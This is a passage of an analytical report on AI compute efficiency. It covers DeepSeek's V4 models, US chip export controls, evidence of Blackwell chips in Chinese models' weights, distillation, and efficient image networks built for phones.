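| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
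| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

By this estimate, V4-Flash used less compute than V3, but its base model beat the base model of V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. It scored lower on some, such as the programming test BigCodeBench, where it got 56.8 and V3.2 got 63.9.

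### V4.1-Flash: a smaller cache

DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash on 10 September. AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools, reread the same instructions, files and earlier results at every step. Most of their work is therefore reading and storing text, and V4.1-Flash uses fewer resources for both.

The model's 40 layers are split into two halves. When the model reads input, nearly all the text passes through only the first half, and the second half takes the data it needs for attention from the first half's output. This nearly halves the computation needed for reading. The design extends YOCO, an earlier one from researchers at Microsoft. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) notes that splitting a model this way doesn't by itself shrink the cache.

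The cache shrinks because layers share it and because DeepSeek stores it in 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), each token takes up 890 bytes, apart from a small fixed store for the latest tokens. The figure can be worked out from the design. Only four layers create cache entries that cover the whole text, and the others reuse them. Each entry has 512 4-bit numbers with their scales, which take 288 bytes, and a 68-byte key for the indexer, making 356 bytes. Three of the layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token:

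3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890

That is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's cache and 1/79 the size of V3's. A million-token text takes 0.9 gigabytes, while V3's design would need 70.

DeepSeek saved more disk space by accepting a small error. Each layer also needs exact data on the latest 128 tokens, which the company used to keep on disk for days in case a user came back. Rebuilding this data exactly for 20 layers would require reprocessing the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens. V4.1-Flash reprocesses only the last 128, which gives an approximate result, and DeepSeek found almost no loss in quality. V4.1-Flash keeps about an eighth as much data on disk as V4-Flash.

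The model also has a table of 196 billion parameters, called Engram, in which it can look up short sequences of two to four tokens. The table can be stored in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the fast memory beside the chip. DeepSeek no longer uses multi-token prediction in pretraining, evidently because it no longer considers the training benefit worth the trouble. It instead trains a replacement module afterwards, without changing the main model, and uses it only to speed up generation.

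In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash's base model matched V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. If the estimates in the table are right, it did so with less than half the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.2 in five months. DeepSeek credits part of the gain to better training data. The gain covers only the final training run, so it excludes whatever the company spent on finding the improvements.

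The savings lowered DeepSeek's prices. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that a million off-peak input tokens cost $0.003 if cached and $0.15 if not. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens a hundred times would pay 3 cents with the cache and $1.50 without it. DeepSeek also began to phase out V4-Pro and sent its users to the smaller model.

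A 17 October update to V4.1 Flash improved its performance on reasoning, coding, agent tasks and image understanding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* describes the new version as closer to the leading models.

A smaller cache is useful on any hardware, because companies with plenty of compute also pay to store and reread long texts. By September 2026, DeepSeek's efficiency work was addressing much more than the H800's slow links.

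### Moving to Huawei's chips

Much of V3's engineering was specific to Nvidia chips, and software written for those chips does not run on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative. PTX code is useless on Ascend, the method for adding up 8-bit products corrects a weakness in one generation of Nvidia hardware, and the limit of four servers suited a particular gap between link speeds.

For V4, DeepSeek wrote a single program that handles both the computation and the communication of an expert layer. It divides the experts into small groups. While the chip computes one group, it receives the data for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested the program on both Nvidia and Ascend chips running already trained models, and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as well-optimised software that keeps the steps separate. For tasks that need very quick responses,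 it was up to 1.96 times as fast.

The version DeepSeek released publicly, MegaMoE, is for Nvidia chips. A laboratory that wants the same speed on Ascend needs an equivalent program written for that chip. The same applies to many other parts of V4. The model would need hundreds of small steps if it were built from standard operations, and DeepSeek replaced most of them with custom programs that combine several steps.

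Some of the work carries over to other chips. DeepSeek calculated how fast a chip's links must be for V4-Pro's communication to fit within its computing time. The chip should perform at most 6,144 operations for each byte it can send, so one that performs 600 trillion operations a second needs links of about 100 gigabytes a second. Faster links bring little benefit. Chip makers can use this ratio as a target, and a chip with modest links can run the model well if its computing speed is in proportion.

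Designing for several kinds of chip also meant giving up some accuracy. The indexer in V4.1-Flash uses a standard 4-bit format because many makers' chips support it, although other formats were more accurate in DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek could choose a more accurate format for the main cache because the software converts the numbers back before using them, so the chip doesn't have to support the format directly.

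Adapting a finished model also takes training software that works on the new chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models, with all parameters trainable, on Huawei's Ascend SuperPOD, which links many Ascend chips.

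## Chinese laboratories as a test of compute restrictions

DeepSeek is one of several Chinese laboratories that have built strong models since the United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022. Many people treat the restrictions as a natural experiment because they targeted the compute of one group of researchers and not another, so comparing the two groups might show how scarcity affects efficiency research. The comparison works only if the rules reduced the Chinese laboratories' compute and those laboratories did not rely on the work of unrestricted ones, and neither condition held very well.

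### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the links on a finished A100 by blowing fuses, without reducing its processing power. Nvidia sold the result as the A800, and the H800 followed after a minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the two chips until October 2023. By early 2024, smugglers were moving H100s into China on a large scale.

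Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

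In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. News of the plan had come out in July, which gave Chinese buyers five months to stockpile, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out. A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, followed in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

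The rules then loosened for a time. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Nvidia could then apply to sell its H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the sales. Supply remained uncertain, however. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* that Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences, and that Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, held up about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong.

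The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips need a licence if they go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s at one site or a group of linked sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

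Before that rule, Chinese companies did not face a compute plateau. Kok and colleagues cite one analyst's estimate that overseas data centers supplied about 30 percent of these companies' AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this overseas compute would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, which is about the rate at which worldwide chip sales are growing. The controls therefore tested what happens when a group has less compute than its rivals but its supply keeps growing.

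### Whether scarcity produced the innovation

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. It reasoned that companies with almost unlimited compute feel less pressure to use it efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not win by adding more chips. Brookings expected China to eventually make its own leading-edge chips and to have efficient algorithms ready for them.

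RAND and CSIS both replied that DeepSeek had not been short of good chips for long. Its parent company, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s before the rules began, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could legally buy for a year. RAND calculated that the H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, the chip Nvidia could still sell to China afterwards. CSIS added that High-Flyer was already obsessed with efficient computing as a trading firm, and that DeepSeek's gains continued an industry trend instead of speeding it up.

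They also argued that more chips would have taken the Chinese laboratories further. RAND noted that scarcity limits the experiments needed to find efficient methods, and that the companies leading AI are not the ones with the least compute. That comparison is weak, because small companies also lack staff, data and customers. CSIS noted that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. The controls may thus have widened the gap by increasing the American supply of chips as well as reducing the Chinese one.

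Much of this dispute arises because Brookings is describing the direction of research, while its critics are describing total progress. Under directed innovation theory, scarcity can push research towards efficiency while slowing progress overall. The H800's slow links clearly shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering, which supports Brookings on direction. The evidence on total progress is indirect, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted chips. DeepSeek was merely on trend, which also supports neither side well, because a laboratory that stays on trend with less compute for experiments has either done better research than its rivals or learned from them.

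Chinese executives have consistently described the shortage as a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". CSIS also reports his estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to their use of H800s. That explanation is hard to reconcile with CSIS's own account that the H800 was good enough that buyers saw no reason to smuggle H100s.

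Chinese executives have since warned about falling behind. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, said that the gap with American AI may be "actually widening". After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and that a future generation of the company's model could take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its data center plans. DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, so these cannot quickly replace rented ones. The executives have reason to complain, because they want more chips and can blame delays on a shortage, but none of them has said that the shortage helped.

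### Traces of restricted chips in published models

Several Chinese laboratories probably had better chips than the rules allowed them to import. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a report that smugglers had dismantled data centers abroad and shipped their Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched. An American official later told Reuters that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

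On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The evidence comes entirely from the models' public weights, the values of their trained parameters.

Before training starts, software fills a model's parameters with numbers that look random but are determined by one starting number, the seed. A chip splits this job among many parallel threads, each of which writes its own series of numbers at regular intervals. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, illustrates this with people filling a row of boxes. With 48 people, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the first fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on chips with different thread counts.

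The number of threads is 2,048 per processor core. Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 chips, from the Hopper generation, have 132 cores and use 270,336 threads. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 cores, depending on the version, and use 303,104 or 311,296 threads.

Training then changes most of the parameters but barely moves a few, such as those for tokens that never appear in the training text. Even the parameters that change keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and thread layouts for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested it on parameters he had left out of the search.

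| Laboratory | Latest earlier model with a Hopper trace | First models with a Blackwell trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The sixth model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro. It shares K3's seed, so it may simply be K3 with more post-training.

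The matches are very unlikely to be chance. With so many combinations, the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations from the average. Each of the six models has a match at least 49 standard deviations away, and one reaches 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For V4-Flash and Kimi K3, DePue reproduced the match on actual Blackwell chips.

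The trace shows which chip created the starting values. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the laboratory also trained the model on that chip. The trace doesn't show where the chips were, how the laboratory got access to them or whether anyone broke the law, since a company could rent Blackwell chips abroad. AMD's MI300X, which also needs an export licence for China, can produce the same layouts in an unusual configuration. DePue ruled out the MI300X for V4-Flash using 377 values that the two makers' chips calculate slightly differently. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models but has not ruled it out.

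DePue estimates that if the laboratories did train on Blackwell chips, each run used between 500 and 3,000 of them for two or three months. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. Even 500 Blackwell chips would exceed the limit in the November rule, because they have far more computing power than 760 H100s.

V4 needs fewer operations on any chip, so these findings do not affect that gain, but they make V4 poor evidence of what a laboratory can do without restricted hardware. V3 remains better evidence. Its Hopper trace is consistent with H800s, although it would look the same if DeepSeek had used H100s, and CSIS notes that many of V3's design choices make most sense with slow links between chips.

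The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all have Hopper traces. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on other specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in it. These companies offer a somewhat cleaner test. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in the same range as DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind leading closed models. This suggests that a laboratory does not need Blackwell chips to stay that close. But the traces do not show how many chips a company used, and Zhipu may have learned a good deal from stronger models.

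### Inventing, copying and distilling

The other reason the experiment's two groups are not separate is that laboratories learn from their rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, roughly the position several Chinese companies were in. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

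An efficiency method narrows the gap in effective compute between two laboratories only if it helps the one with less compute more. If it multiplies the poorer laboratory's effective compute by p and the richer one's by q, a tenfold gap becomes 10 × q/p. Mixture of experts could widen the gap. Under the formula that Tian and colleagues fitted, the multiplier is about 1.3 times as large for a laboratory with ten times the compute, so a tenfold gap would become about thirteenfold if both laboratories adopted the method.

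A compute-poor laboratory could invent better methods than its rivals. It has a reason to try risky designs, because a failed run costs it less than it would cost a company with a much larger training budget. But compute-rich laboratories can run more experiments, and they pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks compute-rich laboratories may be more likely to invent new methods, because the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

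Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Knowing that something is possible saves a great deal of searching. But a copier still has to train its own model, and if that takes three months, its rival gains three months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed most of the cost of research. Compute-rich companies can copy too, especially when their rivals publish their weights and methods.

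Distillation is the only route that clearly favours the weaker side, because a laboratory can only learn much from a model stronger than its own. It can also take very little compute. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distil much of its reasoning into another model. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a four-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. This excludes the compute used to pretrain the teacher and student models.

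DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
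| Distilled into Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The gain from distillation depends heavily on the test. The distilled model with 7 billion parameters is within five points of R1 on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA.

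Broader evidence also suggests a severalfold gain, though the measures are not directly comparable. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Other improvements contributed to this result, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than OpenAI's GPT-5, yet users preferred GPT-5 only 56 percent of the time. However, small models do much worse on tests of knowledge.

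Outsiders know little about how much Chinese laboratories distil American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. On its own, this is weaker evidence than CSIS suggests, because a model could also learn that answer from the large amount of ChatGPT text on the web.

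Distillation also has limits. Companies can keep their best models private, and a laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 trailed leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. This could be because American models refuse many hacking requests, so their outputs teach little about hacking.

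Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but probably do not close it. The author says the evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. He also expects American companies to gain more from AI that speeds up AI research, because they can run more of it.

### How large the gap is now

American and British government testers and Epoch AI have all measured the lag in months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks.

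| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open models behind closed ones, UK AI Security Institute (The Decoder) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

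Stronger claims about the gap between Chinese and American models usually rest on a narrow test. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after it came first in an Arena test of front-end coding. China Daily, a state newspaper, put the performance gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), but a few points on a benchmark can take many months to gain. In the other direction, the US government's low estimate of K3's hacking ability came from CAISI's results on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

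The gap in training compute is wider and harder to measure. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and ten times that for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The largest pretraining runs today take an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, about fifty times as much, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took less than 10²⁶, at most ten times as much as V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the gap had grown, though not dramatically.

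The gap in effective compute implied by a lag in months depends on how fast effective compute grows. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows about 11.5-fold. A seven-month lag is then a gap of 11.5^(7/12), or about fourfold, and a laboratory that started with a tenth of the compute would have made up a factor of about 2.5 by distilling, copying and inventing. That fits Epoch AI's conclusion. But with Epoch AI's own best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the same lag is nearly a ninefold gap, and the Chinese laboratories would have made up almost nothing.

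The same conversion can be applied to a case in which compute stops growing everywhere. If efficiency doubles every 13 months at fixed compute, an estimate derived from Gundlach and colleagues, a fourfold gap would take 26 months to close. A compute-poor laboratory that now seems close behind would then seem more than two years behind, even though its disadvantage had not changed.

### Cleaner tests to come

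The November 2026 rule has a precise start date and affects some companies more than others. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they have invested in data centers in China. The analyst expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most because they would have to rent from their rivals. Researchers could compare how the two groups' models improve over the next year or two. If scarcity spurs useful innovation, Moonshot and MiniMax should lose less ground than would be expected from their loss of compute.

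Other changes will complicate that comparison. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months, and names both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

A large model pretrained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips would be a stronger test, because its developer could not have used restricted Nvidia hardware for the final run. DeepSeek has adapted V4 to run on Ascend, and other researchers have post-trained V4 there, but pretraining is much more demanding. DePue's method could help check a claim that a model was pretrained on Ascend, as it helped check the claim about Meituan's model. Even then, the controls have not fully restricted the supply of Ascend chips. RAND notes that TSMC in Taiwan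 made at least hundreds of thousands of the processors for Huawei in violation of the controls, and that China probably stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory to keep making chips for a while.

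## What became of efficient architectures built for phones

Developers of phone software faced hardware limits long before export controls reached Chinese laboratories. A phone has one small chip, little memory and a battery, and an app that recognises objects through the camera must process each picture in a fraction of a second. From about 2017, researchers at Google and elsewhere designed image-recognition networks to fit these limits. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

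### Filtering and mixing separately

An image network represents a picture as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. An ordinary convolution computes each output channel by adding up all the input channels in a small window of positions, using learned weights. This single step both finds patterns across neighbouring positions and combines channels.

Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, built almost a whole network from a cheaper operation, the depthwise separable convolution. It filters each channel on its own, then mixes the channels at each position without looking at the neighbours. With a window of k by k positions, M input channels and N output channels, the multiplications at each position are

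ordinary: k² × M × N

separable: k² × M + M × N

A separable convolution needs 1/N + 1/k² times as many multiplications as an ordinary one, where N is the number of output channels and k is the width of the window. For a 3 × 3 window and 256 output channels, that is 1/256 + 1/9 = 0.115, a reduction by a factor of about 8.7. If there are also 256 input channels, the separable version needs 67,840 multiplications at each position instead of 589,824. Nearly all of them mix channels, so moving to a 5 × 5 window adds only 6 percent, while the same change multiplies an ordinary convolution's total by 2.8.

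On ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the separable network scored 70.6 percent with 569 million operations per picture. The same network with ordinary convolutions scored 71.7 percent with 4,866 million.

*MobileNetV2* (2018) introduced a block called the inverted bottleneck. Earlier networks reduced the number of channels before the compute-heavy filtering step and increased it afterwards. Filtering each channel separately takes little compute, so the inverted bottleneck increases the number of channels first, filters them, and then reduces the number again, which leaves less data to store between blocks.

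### Scaling a small network up

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, let a program design the network. In automated architecture search, the program assembles candidates from a menu of blocks, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. Their score was

accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^−0.07

In the search that produced EfficientNet-B0, a network with twice the operations of another had to be about 5 percent more accurate to score as well, for example 81 percent instead of 77. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.1 percent accuracy with 390 million operations. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network from 2015, reached 76.0 percent with 4.1 billion.

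Tan and Le then scaled up this phone-sized network. Increasing only one of depth (the number of layers), width (the number of channels) or picture resolution stopped helping at around 80 percent accuracy, so they increased all three together. Each step multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and resolution by 1.15. Operations grow in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step multiplies them by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. Three steps give a network 1.7 times as deep and 1.3 times as wide, with pictures 1.5 times as large on each side, for about seven times the operations.

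The largest EfficientNet, B7, matched the best ImageNet result of the time, 84.3 percent, with 8.4 times fewer parameters than the previous record-holder. Tan and Le searched for the design and the scaling factors only on small networks, because searching among large ones would have taken too much compute. In this case, small experiments were a good guide to larger models.

Networks designed to run with little computation also took little to train. Hernandez and Brown measured how many operations it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. After 2014, every network that set a new low was small enough to run on a phone.

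| Network | Reduction in training operations compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 44 times |

Training efficiency doubled every 16 months. This result depends somewhat on how long AlexNet trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the data, and counting only those passes would cut the 44-fold gain to 30-fold. The target accuracy is also easy for small networks to reach.

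### Counted operations and measured speed

All these gains are measured in operations, but a chip also spends time fetching data. *ShuffleNet* (2017) reports that a network with 18 times fewer operations than AlexNet ran only about 13 times faster on a phone's processor.

The gap was wider on data-center chips. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared published networks on an Nvidia V100. EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of operations or parameters, but they ran slower than two other families, RegNet and the transformer-based Swin, for a similar number of operations.

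Architectures with low operation counts can still run slowly, for several reasons. Filtering one channel at a time does little arithmetic for each number the chip fetches from memory. A deep network has to run its layers one after another, while a wide one gives a parallel chip more to do at once. Splitting a large multiplication into smaller ones can remove 75 percent of the operations and still run slower on Nvidia chips, whose software is better suited to single large multiplications. Tan and Le's search rewarded low operation counts rather than speed because they were not designing for any particular device.

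Howard and colleagues had recognized part of the problem and put about 95 percent of MobileNet's operations into the mixing step, which is plain matrix multiplication and runs on highly tuned software. Even so, the 44-fold reduction in training operations probably overstates the saving in training time on the chips researchers used.

### Convolution and transformers at large scale

The Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats each one as a token. Unlike a convolutional network, it has almost no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the architecture and found that it needed 2 to 4 times less pretraining compute than ResNets to reach the same performance. Adding convolutional layers at the front helped slightly at small compute budgets, but the benefit vanished in larger models. Sutton described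 this pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then stops helping.

However, the comparison used old convolutional networks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained newer ones, called NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images, with an amount of compute close to what the best transformers used. They estimated each model's training time on two generations of Google's AI chips.

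| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Core hours on TPU-v4 | Core hours on TPU-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | Over 500,000 |

(The paper prints the NFNet's TPU-v3 figure as 250, evidently meaning thousands.) The convolutional network needs slightly less computing time than equally accurate transformers on the newer chip and slightly more on the older one. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model, and that this "reinforces the bitter lesson".

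Some phone techniques also worked at this scale. *CoAtNet* (2021) uses MobileNetV2's block in its early layers and attention in its later ones. It reached 90.88 percent accuracy with 1.5 times less computation than ViT-G/14. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined separate filtering and inverted bottlenecks with other modern design choices. Its networks matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size and ran slightly faster.

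Poor scaling was therefore not the reason convolution lost to transformers. Smith and colleagues mention another advantage of transformers, which is that developers can use similar components for text, images and sound.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its components existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

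Capsule networks were designed to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have been worth scaling, because few people could afford to test them at scale.

Hooker also named two compression methods that the chips of 2020 could not exploit, and expected new chips to support them within a few generations. She was largely right about the first, which gives different weights different precision. Google's Gemma 4 models for phones mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights. The second, unstructured pruning, deletes individual weights anywhere in a network. It still needs special support that standard phone hardware lacks, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026*. Phone developers instead delete whole layers or attention heads.

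The hardware lottery could favour the wrong methods when compute stops growing. By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so chip makers design for models that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which had done better than next-word prediction when trained repeatedly on the same text. A laboratory short of training text might then reject diffusion because it runs slowly on the laboratory's chips.

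### Language models on phones

Phones now run language models, which have a different bottleneck, memory bandwidth. To write each token, the chip has to read all the weights in use from memory. Edge AI and Vision Alliance, summarising an article by Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi, puts a phone's memory bandwidth at 50 to 90 gigabytes a second and a data-center chip's at 2 to 3 terabytes a second. The smallest Gemma 4 model takes up 4.6 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and 0.8 gigabytes compressed, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). At 60 gigabytes a second, a phone could therefore write at most 13 tokens a second with the 16-bit version and 75 with the compressed one. A method that reduces arithmetic but reads just as many weights would barely help.

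Google's Gemma 3n, a model for phones released in June 2025, read images with MobileNet-V5, a descendant of the original 2017 MobileNet and ten times the size of the largest MobileNet-V4. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) reports that MobileNet-V5 ran 13 times faster with low-precision weights, and 6.5 times faster without them, than the transformer it replaced when both ran on a Pixel phone. It was also more accurate, though Google had distilled it from other models and had not distilled the transformer.

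In Gemma 4, Google went back to a transformer for reading images on phones. With 8-bit arithmetic, the new encoder takes 44 percent less time than Gemma 3n's on newer hardware. It also has half as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate image encoder. It uses one matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters in place of the 550 million parameters that larger Gemma 4 models use to read images.

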